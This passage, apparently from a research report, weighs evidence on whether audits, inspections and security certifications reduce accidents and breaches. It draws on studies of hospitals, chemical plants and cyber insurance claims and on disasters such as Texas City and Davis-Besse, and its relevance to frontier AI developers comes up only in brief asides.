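Most industries don't assign audits at random, so researchers have to compare companies that chose an audit with companies that didn't. The two groups may have differed from the start, a problem called selection bias. For example, a company with careful managers may have few accidents and also be inclined to choose an audit, so the audit itself may have done nothing to prevent accidents.

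OSHA runs voluntary programmes that recognise workplaces with good safety systems, and it reports that members' injury rates are far below the average for their industries. But a workplace must have a below-average rate to join and to stay in, so members would have below-average rates even if membership did nothing.

Looking at whether members improved over time doesn't help much. Levine gives the example of 100 companies with average injury rates that adopt the programme's methods in the hope of joining. Suppose the methods are useless. Two years later, some of the companies will have fewer injuries by chance, and only those may join. The members' records will then show companies that started out average, adopted the methods and became safer.

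Selection can also make a useful check look harmful. Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous than uninspected ones. But injury rates usually fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, which makes an inspection prompted by the bad year look more effective than it was.

### Hospitals during and after an inspection

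Private organisations accredit most American hospitals. The largest, The Joint Commission, sends inspectors without warning. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during an inspection week with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after. Comparing each hospital with itself largely avoids selection bias.

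The study covered about 1.7 million admissions of Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death in every 830 admissions. The gap was larger at major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points. The effect could be very small, since the 95% confidence interval for all hospitals runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points.

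Death rates rose again once the inspectors had left. The researchers also found no significant change in the safety measures they examined, such as rates of a common hospital infection. Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, reports their suggestion that staff were more alert because someone was watching. The findings are good evidence that observation can change behaviour, but they also suggest that the hospitals worked less carefully in an ordinary week, so anyone relying on what the inspectors saw would have slightly overestimated the usual standard of care.

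Accreditation is meant to improve hospitals permanently. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state inspectors reviewed instead, using records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over. Healthcare Dive reports that 10.2% of patients with common medical conditions died within 30 days at accredited hospitals, against 10.6% at the others. For surgical patients, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. Crist reports that accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), and that hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

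The study compares hospitals that had private accreditation with hospitals that had state review, and finds little reason to prefer either. Every hospital had some kind of outside inspection, so the study can't show what would happen without one. Hospitals also choose between the two, so even the small differences may reflect the kinds of hospital that seek accreditation.

Pellegrini (2019), writing for the American College of Surgeons, objected that most published research is more favourable. Of 170 statistical analyses, 135 favoured accreditation or certification and only four were negative. He also argued, reasonably, that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. However, the count is weak evidence because many of the studies may share the same bias. If better hospitals tend to seek accreditation, simple comparisons could make it look effective even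 if it had no effect.

Reviews that look only at patients' health are somewhat less one-sided. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 such studies, of which 15 found a benefit and five did not. In some of the favourable studies, patients did better at hospitals that complied more fully with the standards, but well-run hospitals probably find it easier to comply. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant overall improvement in safety or effectiveness after accreditation at hospitals followed over time. Deaths in hospital may even have risen, though the researchers could not establish why.

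### Self-audits and outside audits at chemical plants

After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, which killed thousands of people, the chemical industry set up the Responsible Care programme. Members had to follow safety codes and audit their own plants. Their chief executives signed annual reports and met regularly, and executives from leading companies pressed those that lagged behind.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 American plants between 1988 and 2001, counting accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. In the raw figures, 1.59% of plants owned by members of the self-regulation program had an accident in a given year, compared with 1.12% of other plants, perhaps because companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join.

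To correct for this, the researchers looked for something that encouraged companies to join but had no effect of its own on accidents. They chose the share of a company's toxic emissions that fell under strict new air pollution rules. Responsible Care required members to reduce pollution, and a company that had to do so anyway could join at little extra cost. Using this measure, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction.

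That estimate is hard to believe. It implies that without the programme about 4.3% of members' plants would have had an accident each year, nearly four times the actual rate at other plants. The method also fails if the companies most affected by the air rules handled more dangerous chemicals in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

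In 2005, Responsible Care began to require certification by an outside auditor, which allowed a more direct test of external audits. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared changes in accidents at members' and non-members' plants, using data from 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But it does not support the idea that adding outside certification to existing self-audits makes plants much safer.

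A voluntary programme may also weaken other checks. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly gentler ones. If inspectors relax because a company has a certificate, a weaker check may replace a stronger one.

### Certificates, airlines and nuclear plants

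There is some better evidence for certified safety management. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that injuries fell after certification. Simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would therefore wrongly attribute the whole difference to the certificate. Because certification was voluntary, the fall in injuries may also reflect other improvements made at the same time by managers who had just decided to take safety seriously.

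The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, keeps a register of airlines that have passed its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), and its members must be on it. IATA's figures usually show a lower accident rate for registered airlines than for others, but selection bias could explain much of the gap. To pass, an airline needs money, trained staff and well-kept aircraft, which would make it safer even without an audit. Registered airlines may also be more likely to come from countries with strong regulators. A fairer test would compare the same airlines' accident rates before and after their first audit, adjusting for the long-term fall in accidents across the industry.

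American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its review teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other companies, visit and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can increase a plant's insurance costs. The reviewers come from within the industry, but they have good reason to be strict because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all nuclear plants.

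Emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants have become much rarer since INPO began its reviews. Nobody can say how much the reviews contributed, because every American operator belongs to INPO and there are no unreviewed plants for comparison. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO keeps its reports confidential, so outside researchers can't easily check whether its grades predict accidents.

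### Which features go with an effect?

In the checks with the best evidence behind them, someone other than the company chose the inspector, at least part of the checking was unannounced, and a bad result could be expensive for the company. In Gujarat, the auditors scheduled their visits, but the engineers who re-checked their work came unannounced. The outside certificates at chemical plants, which had no measurable effect, came from auditors who depended on the companies for business.

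These features usually occur together, so the studies can't show how much each contributes. A surprise visit might achieve very little if the inspector had no power to punish, and so might a heavy fine if it depended on a friendly auditor reporting the violation. Most of the studies measured injuries, pollution or deaths among hospital patients, which are common enough to count, so their findings may not apply to rarer disasters such as explosions.

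The table ranks the main studies by how well their design separates the effect of the check from other causes, with the strongest first.

| Study | Design | Main result | Surprise? | Who chose the inspector or auditor? | What could follow a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, pollution audits | Random assignment | About 80% fewer false passes; less pollution at the dirtiest factories | Re-checks only | The researchers, at random | Closure or loss of power and water |
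| Johnson and colleagues, federal inspections | Lottery | 3% fewer serious injuries from being chosen; 9% from an inspection | Yes | The government | Fines |
| Barnett and colleagues, hospital inspections | Same hospitals in neighbouring weeks | Death rate 0.12 percentage points lower, only while inspectors were there | Yes | The accrediting body | Loss of accreditation |
| Li and Singleton, federal inspections | Workplaces on either side of a cutoff | About 20% fewer injuries, but not in every year's data | Yes | The government | Fines |
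| Levine and colleagues, California inspections | Random inspections, matched comparison group | 9.4% fewer injuries | Yes | The government | Fines |
| Li and colleagues, outside certification of chemical plants | Changes at members' and non-members' plants | No significant effect | No | Usually the company | Loss of certificate |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, chemical self-audits | Statistical correction for who joined | 69% fewer accidents, with great uncertainty | No | The company audited itself | Pressure from other companies |
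| Lam and colleagues, hospital accreditation | Comparison of two groups of hospitals | Little or no difference in deaths | Yes, in both groups | The accrediting body or the state | Loss of accreditation or state approval |

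## Why have audited organisations still had disasters?

After a disaster at an audited organisation, investigators usually find either that the auditors never examined what failed, or that they reported it and managers did too little. Government inspections reduce ordinary workplace injuries by a few per cent on average, but an explosion or a plane crash can start with a fault that has never hurt anybody.

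### BP's auditors saw it coming

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A faulty instrument showed the level below nine feet and falling while it was rising to 158 feet. The liquid escaped through a drum that vented into the open air, a truck's engine ignited the vapour, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were in or near temporary trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum.

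BP had received warnings for three years, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents:

- In 2002, a BP study reported serious concerns about a possible major accident. Another report that year blamed a decade of lower spending on maintenance.
- In 2003, external auditors found poor equipment, inadequate training and many overdue safety tasks.
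- In 2004, internal auditors found that many relief valves had no design calculations, a problem that had existed for nearly ten years.
- The refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

BP's executives in London and at least one member of the executive board saw the audits and studies. The company spent more on maintenance in 2004, but mostly to meet environmental rules and respond to accidents and breakdowns. Executives then challenged the refineries to cut their budgets for 2005 by 25%. Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that BP promoted and partly carried out this cut despite clear evidence from the audits.

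BP's managers did try to improve safety, but they concentrated on slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Injury rates fell, and executives took that as a sign that the refineries were safe, although injury rates are almost no guide to whether a tower will overflow.

The Board concluded that there were safety failings "at all levels" of BP. At the Board's urging, BP paid for an independent review of its five American refineries, led by James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) was more critical of the audits themselves. It had concerns about the auditors' qualifications, the scope of their work and BP's reliance on its own staff to do it. The auditors mainly checked that BP had the management systems the law required, and BP apparently didn't use the audits to check whether those systems worked. The same findings recurred in later audits. Staff combined the figures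 as reports moved up the company, so senior managers no longer saw each refinery separately.

The Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting, while the Baker panel said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. BP had told the panel not to assign blame, so the Board's finding is the better guide on this point.

### Piper Alpha's fire pumps

Auditors gave a more specific warning before an earlier disaster, on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha. When they examined its fire protection in 1983, staff were switching the fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that the pumps could not start by themselves and suck a diver in. The auditors recommended leaving the pumps on automatic unless divers were working close to the intakes.

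The platform's managers did not adopt the recommendation. When an explosion hit the platform five years later, the pumps were set to manual and nobody could reach the switches, as HSM's *Why safety audits fail* recounts. The disaster killed 167 people. Working pumps might not have saved the platform, since the explosion may also have damaged the pipes and the power supply.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that senior managers had been too easily satisfied that safety procedures were working, because nobody had told them otherwise. He also strongly criticised the government's inspectors, one of whom had visited in June 1988, a few weeks before the disaster, and reported nothing seriously wrong.

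Ignored audit findings don't always cause the accident that follows. HSM also describes a New Jersey Transit train crash in September 2016 that killed one person and injured 114. Federal auditors had told the railway to provide emergency tools and working fire extinguishers, but both were missing on the day of the crash. Their absence might have made a rescue harder, but it did not cause the crash, which federal investigators later blamed on the driver's undiagnosed sleep disorder.

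### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held the coolant in. The lining did not break, which made this a very serious near miss.

FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, was supposed to clean the lid and look for corrosion whenever it refuelled the reactor. In 2000, its staff left hardened deposits on the lid but recorded the cleaning as complete. The company's own quality auditors praised the work as thorough. Reviewers from INPO, the industry's inspection body, also missed the problem.

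The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nearly caught the problem. Other plants had found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, so in 2001 the NRC asked operators about their inspections. FirstEnergy described its past inspections as more complete than they had been. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year, but agreed to let it run until mid-February.

Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not understood how much they mattered. The NRC also considered Davis-Besse well run, so its staff had less reason to follow up. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had accepted the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, though the NRC's chairman disputed this. FirstEnergy later agreed to pay $28 million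 to avoid prosecution over its false statements.

The regulator and the company's auditors both relied on FirstEnergy's account of the lid. Somebody needed to look at the bare metal.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

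The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing paid the employees who did this work, though they were accountable to the FAA for their judgements.

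MCAS became more dangerous during development. Boeing had designed it to make small adjustments in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later let the software act at low speeds too and move the tail about four times as far. Key FAA engineers did not learn how much the system had changed.

After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020 that some of Boeing's delegated employees had known about problems and had not told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. However, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound, and that the aircraft would not necessarily have been safer if the FAA had done all the work itself.

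Both committees could be partly right. FAA engineers with no commercial interest would still have approved MCAS if Boeing had described only the old version to them. But the delegated employees were best placed to notice that the description was out of date, and many of them felt pressure from their employer.

### A "superior" melon farm

On 25 July 2011, an auditor scored Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 out of 100 and rated it "superior". An outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, from the farm's cantaloupes began within about a week and killed at least 33 people.

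That season the farm had installed second-hand equipment that was built for potatoes and hard to clean. It had also stopped adding disinfectant to the water used to wash the melons. The auditor noted the lack of disinfectant on the first page of his report. He still awarded the high score, because the audit followed common industry practice and did not require farms to meet the stricter advice of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He took no samples. FDA inspectors took 39 swabs in September, and 13 contained listeria.

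House Energy and Commerce Committee staff who investigated the outbreak criticised almost every part of this arrangement. The farm had hired the auditing company and knew when the auditor was coming. The company had subcontracted the job, and retailers relied on the resulting score when they bought the melons. The owners told investigators that they had looked for new equipment after an auditor criticised the old machine in 2010. If so, the farm made its melons more dangerous by acting on an audit finding, and the next auditor missed the problem.

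### Why auditors check paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, proposed a general explanation for such failures in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely watch all the work that matters, so they check an organisation's system for controlling that work, mostly by reading its records. The organisation then produces the kind of records auditors look for. Eventually an audit may measure how well a company documents its controls rather than whether they work.

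Power also noticed that when an audit fails, people seldom doubt auditing and more often ask for additional audits. Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011), in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, saw the same reaction after auditors failed to warn of several corporate collapses. Enthusiasm for auditing seemed to grow, and it spread to subjects such as workplace safety.

Pike River, a coal mine in New Zealand, had a ventilation plan that supposedly followed the best international standards but could not work as described. Gas exploded in the mine in 2010 and killed 29 men. In *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, safety researcher Ben Hutchinson discusses the case with Kell and says he thinks the plan may have made managers less worried about gas. Kell, who used to run a construction company, remembers a site where staff proudly showed him folders of safety paperwork, while the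 edge of a raised deck outside had no handrail.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, looked for such problems more systematically. They read 44 reports on major accidents and collected the passages where investigators wrote that an audit could have turned out differently. They found nine kinds of failure and put them in four groups:

- **Understanding:** auditors saw a threat but misjudged how serious it was.
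- **Timing:** known problems got worse and nobody dealt with them adequately.
- **Management:** people were confused about what the audit was for and what it covered.
- **Focus:** auditors neglected the critical hazards, examined paperwork instead of operations, or missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

Hutchinson and colleagues call the last of these "failing silently". Davis-Besse fits this description closely, because the quality auditors praised the cleaning of a lid that was corroding under its deposits.

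*Audit masquerade*, a companion paper by the same researchers, examined 327 corrective actions, the tasks that organisations take on after an audit. The Safety of Work, a podcast about safety research, reports that these were only weakly connected to physical improvements in safety. Hutchinson's own answer to whether audits improve the safety of work was "Possibly, but it depends."

This is better evidence for Power's idea than a list of disasters, because it covers ordinary audits, most of which were not followed by an accident. It still doesn't show that the paperwork was useless, because a corrected procedure can prevent an accident if people follow it, and counting physical changes wouldn't capture that.

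Missing paperwork can also be a sign of real danger. At Texas City, federal rules required a study of whether the tower's relief system was large enough, and by 2005 it was 13 years overdue. After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board found that the drum and the relief pipes were too small. BP's auditors had found one of the refinery's most important problems by checking documents. They reported in 2004 that sizing calculations were missing for many of its valves.

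### Remedies and their results

Most of these cases involve several failures. The table lists the failure that seems to have mattered most in each case and the others that contributed.

| Case | Main failure | Also present |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Managers did too little about the findings | Audits of legal compliance; false comfort from injury rates |
| Piper Alpha | Managers did not adopt the recommendation | False comfort from an absence of bad news |
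| Davis-Besse | People checked reports about the lid instead of the lid | The regulator's concern about the operator's costs; false comfort from a good reputation |
| 737 MAX | The checkers depended on the manufacturer | The FAA did not examine the final version of MCAS closely |
| Jensen Farms | The audit had the wrong scope | The farm hired the auditor; false comfort for retailers |

Some audits have had the wrong scope, and the usual remedy is to measure the hazard that could cause a disaster. After Texas City, the oil industry agreed on standard process safety indicators, such as fires and leaks, and published them in 2010. BP also began to track overdue inspections. Government inspectors had made a mistake similar to BP's. According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), the Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates and so gave less attention to rare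 catastrophes. That approach reduces injuries, but it directs inspectors away from a refinery that has few injuries and a badly corroded pipe. OSHA started a special inspection programme for refineries in 2007.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in 2025, credits the industry with significant progress but doesn't give figures showing how much safer refineries have become. In September 2022, a vessel overfilled at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, and the resulting fire killed two workers. Toledo was one of the five refineries the Baker panel had reviewed.

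**Documents in place of equipment.** Inspecting the equipment itself is the remedy with the clearest success. After acid ate a hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, the NRC ordered plants to inspect the metal of their lids directly. FirstEnergy replaced the damaged lid, and in 2010 inspectors found cracks in the tubes of the replacement. The company repaired them before acid could eat another hole. Reactor lids are easier to inspect because each is a single object in a known place, and by then everyone knew what to look for.

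**Dependence on the client.** In 2020, Congress required the FAA to individually approve the Boeing employees to whom it delegates certification work, and banned managers from interfering with that work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against these employees harder but still possible, for example through decisions about pay. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX because workers had left out its bolts during assembly, a problem largely unrelated to the law.

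The European Union requires banks and listed companies to rotate their financial auditors every 10 to 24 years and limits the consulting work that auditors may sell to them. The Conversation's *Big auditors must be made accountable to the public* predicted that such slow rotation would not stop auditors colluding with clients. Wirecard, a German payments company, had used the same auditor for about ten years when it collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. Faster rotation may not be enough either, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop its pollution auditors from filing false reports.

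Audited organisations can still have disasters when nobody acts on the audit's findings. Many organisations keep a list of findings and require managers to close each one, but this works poorly when managers can close a finding by updating a document. At Texas City, the maintenance software let staff close a repair order without doing the repair, and supervisors signed off equipment checks that nobody had carried out. *Culture Problems Behind Recurrent Findings* (Correa Fuenzalida, 2026) describes a milder version familiar to public-sector auditors, in which managers accept the report, hold a training session and update the manual, but the next audit finds the same problem.

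Fines did not fully solve the problem at BP. In 2009, OSHA proposed fining the company $87 million, a large part of it for hazards at Texas City that BP had agreed to correct after the explosion. Checking again in person would help, but it is expensive, and somebody still needs the power to stop the work. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated a correct warning and let the tests continue, so a better list of findings would not have helped them.

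Another remedy would be to make managers assess safety before they cut a budget. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made 26 recommendations after Texas City, and 25 are closed. In the one still open, the Board asks OSHA to require a safety review of major organisational changes, including budget cuts and staff reductions. Of the 26, this recommendation may most directly address the cause of BP's weak response.

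**False comfort.** A good audit result can make people less careful. Rae and Alexander's *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* uses the term "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people without giving them good grounds for confidence. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, Britain tried to prevent such false assurance by requiring each offshore operator to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that its platform is acceptably safe, and defend it to a new regulator. British waters have not seen a comparable platform disaster since, although equipment and practices have also improved in other ways.

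Safety cases can themselves become paperwork that gives false reassurance. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and the safety case was still accepted.

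### The accidents that didn't happen

Defenders of auditing can fairly reply that investigators study disasters, so they see only the audits that failed. If an auditor finds a cracked pipe and the company replaces it, nobody holds an inquiry.

The 44 reports that Hutchinson and colleagues read can show how audits fail but not how often. Suppose auditors visit 1,000 plants, 20 of which would have a disaster without an audit, and the audits prevent 15 of those disasters. Investigators examine the remaining five and find a failed audit every time. They would write much the same five reports if the audits had prevented nothing and only five plants had ever been in danger.

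Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 2004, BP's internal auditors found common safety failings at 35 of its business units, including widespread tolerance of rule-breaking. An executive who read only that report could not have known that the explosion would happen at Texas City. The warnings about Texas City itself were much more specific, so this is a weak excuse for BP. It is a better excuse for the NRC inspectors at Davis-Besse, who saw signs of leakage at a plant with a good reputation.

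*Culture follows structure*, from England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, credits aviation, nuclear power and rail with "transformative reductions in harm" after regulators required formal safety management, which includes honest checks that controls are working. Those industries also improved their technology and training over the same decades, so the checks may explain only part of the reductions.

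The reply doesn't show that every audit is informative. Jensen Farms' customers wanted to know how likely a farm with an audit score of 96 was to be selling contaminated melons. Finding out would have required testing melons from many audited farms, including the many that never made anyone ill. If almost every farm scores above 90, a buyer learns very little from a score of 96.

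## Do security standards and audits reduce breaches and leaks?

Basic security measures, such as quickly fixing known software flaws, are associated with fewer break-ins by ordinary criminals. Researchers know much less about whether a certificate or an audit adds any protection beyond the measures themselves, and very little about what works against spies and disloyal employees. A customer looking at a supplier's security certificate needs to know how much less often certified suppliers have breaches or leaks than uncertified ones.

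### Which measures go with fewer incidents?

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that compared the security measures of real organisations with the harm they suffered. The most effective measure was reducing the attack surface (the parts of an organisation's systems that an attacker can reach), for example by closing unused network connections. Installing security updates quickly came next.

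Much of the evidence comes from insurers, who know which customers make claims. Coalition, a cyber insurer, found that customers with even one unpatched critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely. Marsh, an insurance broker, compared organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims.

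| Measure | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems, for example by switching off unneeded features | 5.58 |
| Tight control of the most powerful accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring laptops and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training for staff | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| A second login step | 1.44 |

Marsh looked at each measure separately, so hardening may be getting some of the credit for other things that careful organisations do.

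The low figure for the second login step is surprising, because in Microsoft's data that step reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%. Gaps in coverage may partly explain the difference. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, and attackers have a 1% chance each year of taking over any one of them. Without a second step, they will almost certainly take over at least one. If every account has a second step that stops 99% of takeovers, the chance falls to about 10% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). But if 50 accounts lack the second step, the chance is 45% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.9999⁹⁵⁰).

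A company could report on a questionnaire that it requires a second login step even if 50 forgotten accounts lack one. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure, and that laws requiring particular measures are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. A checklist audit would have the same problem, but an auditor who searches for the forgotten accounts might help a good deal.

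Size also matters. Among web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in how much criminals abused its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and most could show only that a security measure was correlated with lower risk. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, one of the insurers whose figures they use. But their main findings don't favour any particular product, since a competent IT team can close network connections and install updates without buying anything.

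### What does a certificate add?

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malware, and timely software updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, outside assessors also test a sample of the organisation's systems.

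On the tenth anniversary of the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme in 2024, the cybersecurity minister said in a published speech that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and that the government could "now prove" that the scheme worked. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), published the same day, gives a figure of 80%, based on claims from 2022.

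Both figures suggest a large benefit. The 80% figure compares organisations that had the same insurance policy, which is fairer than comparing certificate holders with everyone else. But holders are still unusual, since fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate (just over 31,000 of more than five million, The Record reported). Of the holders that Pye Tait surveyed, 76% had taken security measures beyond those the scheme requires, which may account for some of the difference in claims.

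About a third of holders (35%) first obtained a certificate mainly because a government contract required it. Comparing only this group's claims with those of uncertified organisations would be a better test, because this group had less choice about getting certified.

Most of the evaluation's other evidence is opinion. Pye Tait surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the scheme's controls protected them against common threats. However, the organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security, and Pye Tait suspected that many respondents were overconfident. Among the holders that used the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents and 57% found its effect too difficult to judge.

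The evaluation also cites a finding that the controls deal with 99% of the flaws an attacker could exploit from the internet. Woods and Seymour describe a later paper in which the same team invented four companies and checked 200 randomly chosen flaws against their networks. The team assumed that the companies installed updates promptly, which real companies often don't. Attackers also don't choose flaws at random, and they only ever exploit about 5% of them.

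Pye Tait's survey also covered some organisations with ISO 27001, the security standard that several frontier developers advertise. Of 53 that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 29% to 55%. A certificate for managing security systematically evidently doesn't guarantee that all the basic controls are in place.

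Cyber Essentials is meant to stop common, unsophisticated attacks. According to the evaluation, it does not address advanced, targeted ones, so even a perfect result would provide little evidence about whether it could stop a state from stealing model weights.

### Real and symbolic security in hospitals

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue that spending on security can fail because some organisations adopt new technology symbolically, mainly to satisfy regulators, investors or the public, instead of building it into their daily work. They give the example of a sticker advertising a burglar alarm, which may deter burglars even if the house has no alarm.

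A study of more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 counted 938 data breaches. Hospitals with more kinds of security technology, such as encryption and intrusion detection, were more likely to have a breach. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their risk changed over time. Risk levelled off after 2006 in one group but rose steeply in the other, where it rose faster at hospitals with more security technology. The study concluded that the hospitals with rising risk had adopted security technology symbolically, more for appearance than for use.

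Nobody visited the hospitals to check whether staff used the technology. The model identified symbolic adopters by their pattern of breaches, so their higher number of breaches isn't surprising. Six of the seven characteristics the researchers had expected of symbolic adopters, such as being small or run for profit, were associated with that group, which gives the label some independent support. The explanation is plausible and fits Woods and Seymour's point about implementation, but this study is weak evidence for it.

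A programme for electronic health records allowed a better test of certification. Hospitals formally declared that they met a set of American standards, partly about protecting patients' data. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that made the declaration with similar ones that didn't, and compared how the number of breaches changed in each group.

The hospitals that made the declaration had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but saw no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff increased at first and later fell. The early increase might mean that staff were struggling with new systems, or that hospitals had become better at noticing mistakes. The researchers found no link with deliberate breaches by insiders, perhaps because the declaration did nothing to prevent them or because there were too few of them to detect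 an effect.

In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) studied 243 hospitals and found that complying with regulations made no difference to actual security where security operations were already mature. If frontier developers resemble the hospitals with mature operations, outsiders may learn something about them from a certificate without the certificate making them any safer.

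### Why breach counts mislead

Good auditing can make a company's security record look worse. Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues (*The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions*, 2018) found that companies whose internal auditors and security staff worked well together reported more weaknesses in their controls and detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents had caused serious harm.

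Finding more incidents before they do harm is useful, but the result doesn't show whether attackers succeeded less often, because nobody knows how many incidents the other companies missed. Cooperation between internal auditors and security teams is now widespread. In a 2025 survey of North American internal auditors by the IIA, their professional body, more than 80% said meetings with security teams were common.

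Suppose a company has ten break-ins a year and notices three. It then improves both its defences and its monitoring, has five break-ins, and notices four. Its recorded break-ins have risen by a third even though actual break-ins have halved.

Researchers can also get very different counts from the same records. When a hospital group had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it against every hospital in the group, because most groups keep a shared index of patients. They found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010. Kwon and Johnson had used the same databases for the same years but did not count breaches this way, and they found 234.

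Selection bias distorts security figures. Financial companies invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more, so a simple comparison with other companies could make their security look useless. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* how simple statistics on security and harm can produce such spurious results.

The figures also leave out thefts that the victim never notices, and even a very large theft can go unnoticed for a year.

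### The CIA's accredited network

In March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, called Vault 7. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had stolen them a year earlier and the agency hadn't noticed. The investigators estimated that the employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. They couldn't be more precise because the network had kept too few records of what people did on it.

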